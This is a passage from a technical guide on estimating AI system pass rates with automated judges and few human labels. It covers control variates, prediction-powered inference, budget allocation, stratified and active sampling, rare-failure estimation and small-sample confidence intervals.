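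Multipliers above 2 are possible, but these results are weak evidence about a judge grading a single system of its own strength. Pooling answers from several systems raises the correlation, and the DeepSeek figure pools many configurations of models that compression had damaged. Newer judges were not always better. GPT-5-chat did no better than the original GPT-4, whose correlation was 0.811. The DeepSeek study also shows why the agreement rate alone is a poor guide. The judge agreed with the human on 91.4% of responses and with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, on 91.6%, but κ was 0.83 in one case and 0.76 in the other.

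### Ways round the limit

The factor-two limit doesn't apply when the judge makes mistakes less often than the system fails. This is most likely on tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. Even on these tasks, the limit can still apply if the system rarely fails. For example, if a chatbot responds safely to 98% of harmful prompts, a judge that is right 95% of the time makes mistakes on 5% of the responses, while the chatbot fails on only 2%.

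A judge that has the correct answer only needs to decide whether the system's answer means the same thing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on difficult questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. It measured agreement using Scott's π, which is closely related to κ and never larger. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it, which implies multipliers of at least 2.1 and at least 25, respectively. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer.

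MATH doesn't need human graders, because a program can check the answers. But Chandak and colleagues also had people grade 800 responses on each of two science and general-knowledge benchmarks. On these, the best models given reference answers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The method needs questions with a single correct answer, so it doesn't suit translation, summarisation or most coding tasks. Limiting the two benchmarks to such questions removed more than half of their questions.

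For tasks with no single correct answer, a strong model can write the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that such references improved the average accuracy of 11 open judges, whichever frontier model wrote them. This helps less when judging frontier models, since there may be no stronger model to write the reference. A very weak judge can do poorly even with a reference. In *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026), the small model Zephyr-7B scored database queries from 0 to 10 by comparing them with correct ones. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the results of running the queries, enough to save 4–8% of the labels.

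Judges can also use tools to run explicit checks before reaching a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys this approach. If the checks catch errors that the judge would otherwise share with the system, they should raise ρ². Where labels are plentiful, another option is to train a specialised judge. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which adapted a 7-billion-parameter judge to human ratings, cites a 39% gain in effective sample size. That figure leaves out the labels used for training and calibration, so it overstates the saving for a tester who has to collect them.

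**Graded scores.** A graded score often raises ρ², but Dorner and colleagues prove that a version of the factor-two limit still holds. They recalibrate the score by replacing each value with the share of answers at that value that people pass. The *soft agreement* is the average probability that the recalibrated score gives to the actual human verdict. If it is no higher than θ, ρ² is at most one half. They did not prove that the control variate is the best possible estimator for graded scores.

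The optimality theorem assumes that the estimator uses only scores, not the content of each item. A tester who also uses the content could do better by learning where the judge is reliable, such as on short answers but not on long ones. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tried something similar with a 2026 judge, gpt-5.6-terra, on sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled. The judge predicted how the labels would divide, and a regression on features of each item estimated how reliable that prediction was.

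The fitted trust was nearly the same for every item, so the features could add little. Lail attributes this to the short, similar sentence pairs, so more varied material might give a better result. The judge's stated confidence did not help because it averaged above 90 out of 100 and did not track the judge's errors. Even when item features help, the factor-two limit applies to the score that combines them with the judge's verdict, so that score must be more accurate than the judge alone to exceed the limit.

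Adding more judges doesn't help much because judges share too many mistakes. Running one judge repeatedly isn't much better. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found only modest gains from averaging several runs.

Both theorems assume that the tester labels answers uniformly at random. Labelling more answers where the judge is unreliable can reduce the variance further, and a judge that is weaker than the system overall may still be stronger on some topics. On MMLU, though, the multiplier stayed below 2 in all 57 subjects when GPT-4 graded the stronger Claude Sonnet. Even when Claude graded GPT-4, it exceeded 2 in only 6 subjects.

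## Deciding how many items to label and which ones

A pilot gives the tester a rough value of ρ². The tester can then decide how to split the budget between human labels and judge verdicts, and which answers people should read.

### Splitting the budget

With random labelling and the best coefficient, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Y) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M].

More labels reduce the first term and more verdicts reduce the second. Let c_h be the price of a human label and c_j the price of a verdict, including the cost of generating another answer if the pool has to grow. The study then costs c_h n + c_j M.

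At the best split, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whether it goes on labels or on verdicts. One more label reduces the bracket by about (1 − ρ²)/n², and a dollar buys 1/c_h labels. One more verdict reduces it by about ρ²/M², and a dollar buys 1/c_j verdicts. Setting the two effects equal gives

(1 − ρ²)/(c_h n²) = ρ²/(c_j M²), so M/n = √(ρ²c_h / ((1 − ρ²)c_j)).

The size of the budget drops out, so a tester with twice the money should buy twice as many of both.

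Suppose a label costs $2 and a verdict costs one cent. For the chatbot, with ρ² = 0.375, the ratio is √(0.6 × 200), or about 11 verdicts per label. A budget of $900 would buy 426 labels and 4,800 verdicts, for a standard error of 0.0180. Spending it all on labels would buy 450, for a standard error of 0.0216. Using the judge reduces the variance by about 30% at no extra cost.

The exact ratio matters little:

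| Verdicts per label (M/n) | Variance compared with spending everything on labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% higher |
| 2 | 18% lower |
| 5 | 28% lower |
| 11 | 30% lower |
| 25 | 28% lower |
| 50 | 21% lower |
| 100 | 6% lower |

A rough pilot estimate of ρ² is good enough for choosing the number of verdicts per label. A tester who planned with a ρ² of 0.17 would collect about 6 verdicts per label, and the variance would be less than 2% above the minimum. The simulations in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) suggest a similar range, as the benefit of more unlabelled items levels off at about 10 to 20 per label.

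An expensive judge may not be worth its price. At the best ratio, the variance relative to spending everything on labels is

(√(1 − ρ²) + √(ρ²c_j/c_h))².

This is below 1 only if ρ² is greater than 4k/(1 + k)², where k is c_j/c_h. When verdicts are much cheaper than human labels, this threshold is roughly 4k. If a verdict costs one cent and a human label costs $2, any judge with a ρ² above 2% pays for itself. A judge that runs tools and costs 20 cents per verdict would need a ρ² above 33%. If the chatbot's judge cost that much, it would reduce the variance by only 3%.

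Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the corresponding rule for a coefficient fixed at 1. It depends on E, the average squared difference between the human and judge scores. The share of the pool to label is

√((c_j/c_h) × E/(Var(Y) − E)),

and if E is close to Var(Y) or above it, the rule is to drop the judge and buy only labels. With pass/fail verdicts, E is the share of mistakes, 0.16 for the chatbot. The rule would label about 13% of the pool and end up with a variance 18% below that of labels alone, compared with 30% for the tuned coefficient.

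*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) gives a similar closed-form split for estimates at one particular value of the inputs, using a pilot to estimate the variances. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates how to divide one budget among several judges with different prices. Its solution shifts from cheap judges to more accurate, expensive ones as the budget grows. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a method for choosing which judges to use on each item and whether to buy a human label for it.

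### Finding the number of labels for a target

Often the tester starts from the precision the study needs and works back to the budget:

1. Turn the target into a standard error, S. For a 95% interval of plus or minus w, S = w/1.96. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ, S = Δ/(1.96 + 0.84). That chance is the test's *power*.
2. Find the number of labels needed without the judge, n* = Var(Y)/S².
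3. Allow for the judge with Kim's formula, n = n*(1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ²n*/M).

For the chatbot and its pool of 10,000 answers, an interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points would take 897 labels without the judge and 580 with it.

Suppose instead that the developer will release the chatbot only if the test shows a pass rate above 65%. If the true rate is 70%, the developer needs 660 labels without the judge, or 423 with it, to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate exceeds 65%. At the prices above, the study would cost $1,320 without the judge and $946 with it. Using 435 labels and about 4,800 verdicts would give the same power for $918.

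A larger pool of judge verdicts can reduce the number of human labels a study needs. In an example from Kim, ρ² is 0.70 and the study would need 200 labels without a judge. The formula gives 65 labels with 2,000 verdicts and 93 with 400.

Chen and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for a fixed number of unlabelled items and apply it to three biomedical datasets, each with a trained model in the role of the judge:

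| Quantity to estimate | ρ² | Unlabelled items | Labels without the model | Labels with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the shares of two cell types | 0.98 | 500 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 2,000 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | Below 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

In the cell study, the model was almost perfect, but the small pool limited the saving to 61%. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of the planned sizes, the tests had 81–87% power, compared with a target of 80%. The formula was less reliable in simulations with fewer than about 25 labels.

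In the melanoma study, only 1.8% of the images showed a melanoma. The model ranked images by risk reasonably well, but its scores correlated only weakly with such a rare outcome. With random labelling, nearly all the labels go to images without a melanoma. A tester in this position can gain much more by choosing which items to label.

### Labelling by stratum

In *stratified sampling*, the tester divides the pool into groups, called strata, before collecting any labels. People then label a random sample of a fixed size from each stratum. If stratum k contains a share w_k of the pool and its labelled items have an average human score of Ȳ_k, the estimate is the weighted average

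θ̂ = Σ w_k Ȳ_k.

The weights make the estimate unbiased even if some strata get far more than their share of the labels. With a very large pool, its variance is

Σ w_k²σ_k²/n_k,

where n_k is the number of labels in the stratum and σ_k is the standard deviation of the human scores there.

The judge's scores are a natural basis for the strata. With a pass/fail judge, the tester can put the answers it passed in one stratum and those it failed in the other, and label the same proportion of each. The variance is then (1 − ρ²)Var(Y)/n, the same as the control variate achieves with a very large pool. A control variate would make no further correction, because the labeled sample already has the same proportion of passes as the pool.

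For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when n_k is proportional to w_kσ_k, a rule known as *Neyman allocation*. Strata need more labels if they are larger or if their human scores vary more, so equal proportions are not always best. If people give every answer in a stratum the same score, a few labels there are enough.

This rule changes little for the chatbot. The judge marked about 25% of the pool as failing, so proportional sampling would assign 100 of 400 labels to those answers. Neyman allocation would assign 122 to them and reduce the variance by only 1.5%, because the standard deviations in the two strata are similar (0.43 and 0.33).

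*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines stratification with PPI++. It divides the pool into ten equal-sized strata by the judge's score and fits a separate coefficient λ_k in each. In the allocation rule, σ_k becomes the standard deviation of Y − λ_kF, the part of the human score that the correction leaves unexplained. The tester doesn't know σ_k before labelling, so they estimate it from the judge's probabilities. For example, if the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of passing, the implied variance of that answer's human score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

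With proportional sampling and large samples, stratification provably never increases the variance above that of PPI++. It lowers the variance whenever the average human score or the average judge score differs between strata. In tests on Seahorse, a set of machine-written summaries, 300 labels with a judge gave about the same precision as 600 without one. On AttributedQA, where systems must support their answers with a document, PPI++ made confidence intervals up to about 20% narrower than human labels alone, and stratification increased this to about 30%.

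The method requires the tester to score the pool before drawing the labelled sample. If people have already labelled a random sample, the tester can still weight the results by stratum but can no longer change the allocation. The theory also assumes a fixed number of strata with plenty of labels in each.

**Stratifying and correcting use the same information.** In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on three sets of human preferences between chatbot replies and on 19 AttributedQA systems. People had already labelled every item, so the correct averages were known. Each method had the labels for a quarter of the items.

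On the preference data, correcting a random sample with the judge's scores reduced the mean squared error (the variance plus the squared bias) by 5–38%. Dividing the items into ten strata and sampling proportionally, without the correction, reduced it by 7–38%. Doing both reduced it almost no further. Even with the best possible coefficient in every stratum, which a tester could not know, the correction reduced the remaining error by only 1–5% across all the datasets. With coefficients estimated from the labels, it often slightly increased the error.

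Proportional sampling within strata is a good default, since the tester has no coefficient to estimate. But ten strata can be too many for a small study. One of the preference datasets already had four task groups. With a budget of 100 labels, dividing each group into ten strata left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each. Five strata per group gave a lower error.

**Unequal allocation is riskier.** Liu and colleagues also used the judge's probabilities to decide how many labels each stratum should get. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems compared with proportional sampling. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase.

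In the best case, the five strata with the lowest scores contained no variation, so moving their labels to other strata added no error. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in the top stratum as almost certainly good, and the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5, although people had rejected 23% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme before computing the allocation reduced the error in 20 of 27 comparisons, while making them more extreme increased it in 26.

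A pilot can measure the variation in each stratum directly, but small pilots do so imprecisely. For all 19 systems, allocations learned from a pilot did worse than allocations based on the judge's probabilities. Averaging the two allocations did better than using the judge's probabilities alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight comparisons on the preference data.

Learning the allocation from a pilot can also bias the estimate if the tester pools all the labels in each stratum. The pilot results affect how many more labels the stratum gets, and so how much weight the pilot labels carry in its average. The bias reached 1.8 percentage points with the learned allocations. With the averaged allocations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time.

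The tester can also stratify by subject if the judge is more reliable on some subjects than on others. Kim calculates that this saves up to 12.9% of the labels when ρ² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

A bad allocation can add far more labels than the best one saves over sampling every stratum at the same rate. In another of Kim's examples, two strata of 500 items have ρ² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the goal is to match the precision that 200 labels would give without a judge. The best allocation needs 94 labels, and sampling both strata at the same rate needs about 101. A design that put 150 labels in the stratum where the judge was already reliable would need 195 in total.

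### Labelling by the judge's uncertainty

Active labelling takes the same idea down to individual answers. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each answer i its own probability π_i of getting a human label, with higher probabilities where the judge is less certain. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/M) Σ [F_i + (Y_i − F_i)ξ_i/π_i],

where ξ_i is 1 if people label the answer and 0 if they don't. This is the AIPW estimator with unequal probabilities. The judge's error on an answer with a 20% chance of getting a label, for example, counts five times. Because the tester sets the probabilities, the estimate is still unbiased, however poor the judge or its measure of uncertainty.

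The variance is

(1/M) × {Var(Y) + E[(Y − F)²(1/π − 1)]}.

For a given number of labels, the variance of the estimate is lowest when π, the probability of labeling an answer, is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on answers of that kind (the square root of the expected squared error). The tester doesn't know these errors in advance and has to approximate them. For pass/fail scores, Zrnic and Candès use the judge's probability p of a pass and make π proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p. For numerical scores, they train a second model on past labels to predict the size of the error.

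The method requires every answer to have a known probability above zero of being selected for labeling, and people must label every answer selected. The number of labels is random, so it matches the budget only on average.

The main danger is a confident mistake by the judge. Suppose the judge is nearly certain about an answer, and the rule gives that answer a 0.2% chance of getting a label. If people do label it and the judge is wrong, the error gets a weight of 500, which would move the estimate by five percentage points in a pool of 10,000.

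Zrnic and Candès reduce the danger by mixing the active rule with random labelling. If each answer's labelling probability is the average of the active rule's probability and a uniform 4%, every answer has at least a 2% chance of being labelled. The largest possible weight is then 50, and one mistake can move the estimate by at most half a point.

In experiments on survey data, active labelling needed 70–85% fewer labels than human labels alone, but only about 25% fewer than random labelling with the same model's predictions. Most of the saving therefore came from using the predictions rather than from choosing which items to label. In an analysis of census data, where errors varied more, active labelling needed over 60% fewer labels than random labelling. With a survey model trained on only ten people's answers, active labelling did worse than random labelling unless the model was continually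 updated with the new labels.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the data to choose a mixture of active and random labelling. They estimate the variance for a range of mixtures, allowing for mistakes in the estimated errors, and pick the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance. If the error estimates are accurate enough to find the best mixture, the result is never worse than random labelling in large samples.

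Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the active rule to account for prices. The probability that people label an answer rises with the judge's expected error, and they label every answer whose expected error is above a threshold. In one test, the researchers estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in the Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. With the active rule, they reached a typical error of five percentage points on about 40% of the budget needed without the cheap judge. But the test used a panel of Gemini verdicts in place of human labels, and the judge was a smaller model trained to predict those verdicts.

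On AttributedQA, with real human labels, the active rule was only slightly better than random labelling at the best fixed rate. A version given the judge's true errors often did much better, so the problem was the uncertainty measure. With pass/fail scores, the possible gain from active labelling also shrinks as judges improve, because the expected error of a judge that is nearly always right varies little from item to item.

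Active labelling looks better against some baselines than others. Liu and colleagues adapted the robust method to the 19 AttributedQA systems and found a lower error than with random labelling for 18 of them. But the robust method beat the simple average from ten proportional strata for only 4 systems, and a version of the original active method beat that average for only 7. The robust method also exceeded its label budget in about 48% of runs. A tester would usually do better to start with proportional strata, and to depart from proportional labelling only with good evidence that human scores vary much more in some strata than in others.

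### Estimating a rare failure rate

Rare failures are a case where unequal labelling can pay off handsomely. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's outputs are harmful. A judge flags 90% of the harmful outputs and, by mistake, 2% of the harmless ones. In a pool of 100,000 outputs, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Harmless** | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
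| **Total** | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The judge labels 98% of the outputs correctly, but ρ² is only 0.27. False alarms outnumber real failures, so a flagged output has a 31% chance of being harmful. If the failure rate were 0.1%, the same judge would have a ρ² of about 0.04, as low as in the melanoma study.

If people label 1,000 outputs at random, they can expect to find ten harmful ones. The standard error without the judge is 0.31 percentage points, which is large for a rate of 1%. Using the judge as a control variate lowers it to 0.27. Only about 29 of the 1,000 labels go to outputs the judge flags, although flagged outputs include 90% of the harmful ones.

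Neyman allocation fixes this. The standard deviation of the human scores is 0.464 among flagged outputs and 0.032 among the others. Multiplying by the shares of the pool, 2.88% and 97.12%, gives 0.0133 and 0.0311, so 30% of the labels should go to flagged outputs. The results for different allocations are:

| Labels on flagged outputs | Labels on the others | Standard error (percentage points) | Effective sample size | Expected missed failures found |
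|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 (proportional) | 971 | 0.27 | 1,380 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.17 | 3,460 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 700 | 0.14 | 5,000 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.15 | 4,310 | 0.5 |
| 700 | 300 | 0.19 | 2,840 | 0.3 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.31 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

If 300 of the 1,000 labels go to flagged outputs, the variance is about a fifth of what 1,000 random labels would give without the judge. The allocation doesn't have to be exact, but putting 900 labels on flagged outputs loses the entire gain. The remaining 100 labels would then have to represent the unflagged outputs, which are 97% of the pool, and a single harmful output among those 100 would add nearly one percentage point to the estimate.

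The table leaves out the small extra variance from the finite pool. A pool of 100,000 is larger than necessary. At one cent per verdict it would cost $1,000, while a pool of 17,000 would cost $170 and raise the variance by only about 7%. The smaller pool would still contain about 490 flagged outputs, enough to supply the 300.

With the best allocation, however, people label 700 unflagged outputs and find an average of only 0.7 failures that the judge missed, as the last column shows. About half the time they will find none. The estimate will then be around 0.9%, and the usual formula will give a standard error of about 0.08 points instead of the true 0.14, because 700 identical scores have no variance. In those cases a normal 95% interval misses the true rate about one time in four, which lowers its overall coverage to about 88%, so the tester needs an interval designed for small counts.

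More labels are an expensive way out. To find ten missed failures, people would have to label about 9,700 unflagged outputs.

The same difficulty arises when testers change which outputs the model generates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples harmful outputs more often than they normally occur and weights the results to compensate. This produced reliable estimates of the rate of harm with about a tenth as many samples. But *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies a similar method to faulty code and reports that some estimates fell far below the directly counted rate when the samples barely covered the failures. Others were far above it because the whole estimate came from one rare failure that appeared once.

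A more promising remedy is to lower the judge's threshold so that it flags more outputs. Suppose it then flagged 99% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. It would be a worse control variate with random labelling, with a ρ² of only 0.08, but it would be better for choosing what to label. If about 77% of the labels went to flagged outputs, the variance would be about a sixth of that from 1,000 random labels without the judge. It would also matter much less if the labels included none of the failures the judge missed, because those would account for only 0.01 percentage points of the 1% failure rate.

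That argument depends on the judge catching 99% of failures, and the few labels on unflagged outputs can't confirm that rate. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a large set of outputs already known to be harmful. If the chatbot fails in a new way that the judge doesn't recognise, the labelled sample may include no examples of it.

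## Confidence intervals and tests with few labels

The standard 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the chatbot, the corrected estimate is 0.718 with a standard error of 0.0183, so the interval is 0.682–0.754. Human labels alone give an interval of 0.655–0.745, which is 25% wider.

An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which it would contain the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. This one comes very close with 400 labels, but its coverage can be much lower with 20.

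### Why the standard interval can be too narrow

The standard confidence interval can be unreliable with few labels, even without an automated judge. It assumes that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve and that the sample gives a good idea of their size. Suppose people would pass 95% of a system's answers, but they label only 20. There is a 36% chance that all 20 pass, in which case the sample variance is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. As a result, the interval contains the true pass rate only 64% of the time.

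The *Wilson interval* avoids this. It includes every candidate pass rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is computed from the candidate rate instead of from the sample. For 20 passes out of 20, it gives 84–100%. A tester can apply it to a corrected estimate by using the effective sample size in place of the number of labels. For the chatbot, this gives 0.681–0.752, so with 400 labels the choice of interval hardly matters.

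The judge adds another problem, because the tester uses the same labels to fit λ and to estimate the variance. With a very large pool, the estimated variance is

(sample variance of Y − (sample covariance)² / Var(F)) / n.

The subtracted term is a square, so it can't be negative. Mani and colleagues point out that the estimated interval is therefore always narrower than the one from human labels alone, even if the judge's scores are random. With 20 labels and normally distributed human scores, using a random judge raises the true variance by about 5% but lowers the estimated variance by about 5% on average.

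So a tester who has fitted λ can't compare the two intervals to find out whether the judge helped. The comparison works only if λ was fixed in advance, as in plain PPI.

In the extreme case, judge and human agree on all 30 labelled answers, and the formula treats the judge as flawless. But a judge that is wrong 10% of the time would still agree with the human on all 30 in about 4% of studies. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items to the labelled sample, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. The estimated bias stays at zero, but with λ at 1 the labelled sample now adds about nine percentage points of uncertainty either way. The tester should disclose the added items.

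### What it costs to estimate λ

PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone if the tester knows the best λ. Mani and colleagues calculated what happens when the tester has to estimate it. For normally distributed scores and a very large pool, the variance relative to human labels alone is

1 + 1/(n − 1) − ρ²(n − 2)/(n − 1).

The second term is the increase from estimating λ, and the last is the reduction from using the judge. The reduction is larger only if the absolute value of the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), the same threshold as for a single control variate in simulation.

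They also analysed *cross-fitting*, which keeps the two uses of the labels apart. The tester splits the labels into halves, fits λ on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two estimates. Each λ then rests on half as many labels, so the judge needs a correlation above 1/√(n/2 − 2). The last two columns show the variance reduction for a judge with a ρ² of 0.375, as in the running example:

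| Human labels | Correlation needed, all labels used twice | Correlation needed, cross-fitting | Variance removed, all labels used twice | Variance removed, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 22% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 30% | 22% |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 33% | 28% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 35% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 36% | 35% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 37% | 37% |

These thresholds are low, and missing them does little harm. With 20 labels, a useless judge raises the variance by 5%, or by 11% with cross-fitting. An interval that is too narrow is a more serious problem, because the tester won't know it is wrong.

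Scores that are not normally distributed can need more labels. For any distribution, the variance with cross-fitting is the human-only variance, minus a gain proportional to the squared covariance, plus a loss proportional to the expected squared error in estimating that covariance. There is also a small added term because the two halves are not fully independent. The judge increases the variance whenever the expected squared error is larger than the squared covariance. The gain shrinks as 1/n and the loss as 1/n², so large-sample theory leaves the loss out.

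Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data, using AlphaFold's predictions as the judge. The correlation was 0.81, so by the normal formula cross-fitting should have helped with eight labels, but it took about 20. For pass/fail scores, they mapped which method is best at different judge accuracies. With 20 labels, the best method depended on the judge's accuracy. With 50, PPI++ was best at every accuracy they considered plausible in their example.

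Taking the judge's variance from the labelled answers when computing λ avoids part of the error in estimating λ from few labels. PPI++ instead takes the variance from the whole pool, which is larger. If the labelled answers happen to have unusually varied judge scores, both the variance of those scores and their covariance with the human labels will be too large. Dividing the covariance by the labelled variance then cancels much of the error, whereas dividing by the pool variance leaves it in λ.

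With hundreds of labels, the pool and labelled versions are almost identical. With 20 labels, normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.95, the pool version removes 80% of the variance and the labelled version removes 90%. With a pass/fail judge, the pool version also has a small bias, which the labelled version avoids. By Mani and colleagues' formula, this bias would be about 1.4 percentage points for the chatbot with 20 labels, compared with a standard error of eight or nine points.

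### False positives in tests

A test whose standard error is too small will too often find differences that don't exist. Gao and colleagues used simulations to measure how often this happens when comparing two systems. Each item had a human score difference and a metric score difference. The true average human difference was zero, so a one-sided test at the 5% level should report a difference in 5% of studies. They used 800 unlabelled items and ran 10,000 simulated studies for each setting.

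The Z-test divides the corrected estimate by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. With 20 human-labelled items, the false-positive rates were:

| Correlation between human and metric differences | Distribution of differences | Z-test | Z-test with the true variances | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Normal | 7.2% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | Heavy-tailed | 8.8% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
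| 0.7 | Normal | 10.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.7 | Heavy-tailed | 12.3% | 4.1% | 4.9% |

The Z-test works well with the true variances and covariance, so the main problem is estimating them from 20 labels. The same test on human labels alone never had a false-positive rate above 5.9%, because it requires estimating only one variance.

The better metric produced more false positives. With a good metric, the variance formula subtracts one large, uncertain number from another, so the resulting variance estimate is small and can easily be far too low. On real translation data, where the metrics correlated only weakly with human score differences, the intervals' coverage stayed close to 95%.

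The permutation test doesn't need a variance formula. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the metric's average difference from each metric difference.
2. Compute the corrected estimate, including λ.
3. For each item, toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of its human and metric differences. Reverse both or neither.
4. Compute the estimate again, with a new λ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times. The p-value is roughly the share of these estimates that are at least as large as the original one.

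Refitting λ each time lets the test account for the uncertainty from estimating it. However, the test assumes that the pairs of differences are symmetric around their average, so that a deviation in one direction is as likely as an equal deviation in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues simulated only distributions that satisfy this assumption.

Pass/fail scores may not meet the test's symmetry assumption. The difference between two pass/fail verdicts can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the judge favours one system, the average difference isn't zero, and the differences usually can't be symmetric around that average. The test also doesn't suit a single pass rate. To test whether a rate exceeds 65%, the tester would subtract 0.65 from each score, leaving values of 0.35 and −0.65, which aren't symmetric around zero.

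The Z-test detected real differences more often than the permutation test, especially with few labels. Some of that advantage must come from the Z-test's standard errors being too small, so the higher detection rate isn't a good reason to prefer it.

### Remedies and what they cost

**A regression interval.** Simulation researchers have long treated the control variate estimate as a point on a fitted line and used the standard interval for such a point:

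θ̂ ± t × s × √(1/n + (F̄ − E[F])²/Σ(Fᵢ − F̄)²).

Here s² is the sum of squared distances from the line divided by n − 2, and t comes from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. With 20 labels, t is 2.10 for a 95% interval, compared with 1.96 under the normal distribution. The last term widens the interval when the labelled sample's average automated score is far from the pool's, because errors in the slope then matter more. The interval is exact if the pool is very large and the human scores scatter normally, with constant spread, around a straight line. Its only drawback is that it is slightly wider than the normal interval, though pass/fail scores satisfy its assumptions only roughly.

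Cross-fitting removes the bias from fitting λ, whatever the distribution of the scores. In the protein data, using all 20 labels both to fit λ and to compute the estimate gave 95% intervals that covered the true value only 87% of the time, while cross-fitting roughly matched the coverage of human labels alone. But with 20 labels, cross-fitting loses about a quarter of what the chatbot's judge could contribute, and with ten labels it loses nearly all of it.

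**Shrinking λ.** Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, also found that PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone when labels are scarce. Since λ is a regression slope, they borrowed a standard remedy for unstable slopes, *ridge regression*:

λ = Cov(Y, F) / (Var(F) + α),

multiplied as usual by 1/(1 + n/N). The constant α pulls λ towards zero, and cross-validation on the labelled sample determines its size. For the chatbot's judge, whose variance is about 0.20, an α of 0.05 would shrink λ by a fifth. If λ was right to begin with, this loses very little. If the judge is useless, it removes over a third of the added variance.

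On a set of scientific datasets, the ridge version and a version that passes the judge's score through an S-shaped curve both matched or beat human labels alone. The curve suits cases where the judge gives graded scores and the human labels are pass/fail, but it adds little when the judge's scores are also pass/fail.

Eyre and Madras note that a widely used PPI program restricts λ to between 0 and 1. The restriction is a drawback when labels are plentiful, but it may help with only 20 labels, because a negative λ is then more likely to be noise.

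Shrinking makes the estimate more stable but doesn't fully correct the interval, which still treats λ as if it had been known in advance.

*A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (Zrnic, 2024) replaces the variance formula with bootstrap resampling. The method draws n labelled and N unlabelled items at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and computes the corrected estimate. It does this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

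The method works for almost any quantity, including ones with no convenient formula, such as a correlation. In most of Zrnic's tests, its intervals were about as wide as those of PPI, but for a median they were much narrower. Coverage was about right, except in one example where it was slightly too low.

The bootstrap is useful for unusual quantities, but its justification assumes a large sample, so it doesn't solve the problem of having few labels. The tuned version also chooses λ in a preliminary round and then keeps it fixed, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty in λ. In simulations without a judge, Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow with fewer than 100 items. In one test with 20 real pass/fail items, two common versions covered the true value 88% and 82% of the time.

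**Bayesian intervals.** A Bayesian analysis describes each unknown by a probability distribution and updates it with the data. Hofer and colleagues did this for plain PPI and got virtually the same intervals as the standard method. Their *chain rule estimate* for pass/fail judges is more useful. It is a Bayesian version of post-stratification with two groups, the items the judge passed and the items it failed. The computer draws plausible values for the judge's pass rate and for the human pass rate in each group, combines them into an overall pass rate, and repeats this 10,000 times. If the judge sometimes answers "unknown", those items form a third group.

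For the chatbot, the interval is about 0.68–0.75, as before. The two methods differ more when a group has few labels or its labels are all the same. Suppose people pass all 15 of the labelled answers that the judge passed. The standard formula then treats the pass rate in that group as exactly 100%, while the Bayesian version allows it to be as low as about 85%.

This also helps with the earlier example of rare failures, where people label 300 flagged outputs and 700 unflagged ones. If 94 of the flagged outputs and none of the unflagged ones are harmful, the standard interval for the overall failure rate is 0.75–1.05%, which makes no allowance for missed failures. The Bayesian interval is roughly 0.8–1.3%, with nearly all of the extra width at the top to account for possible missed failures.

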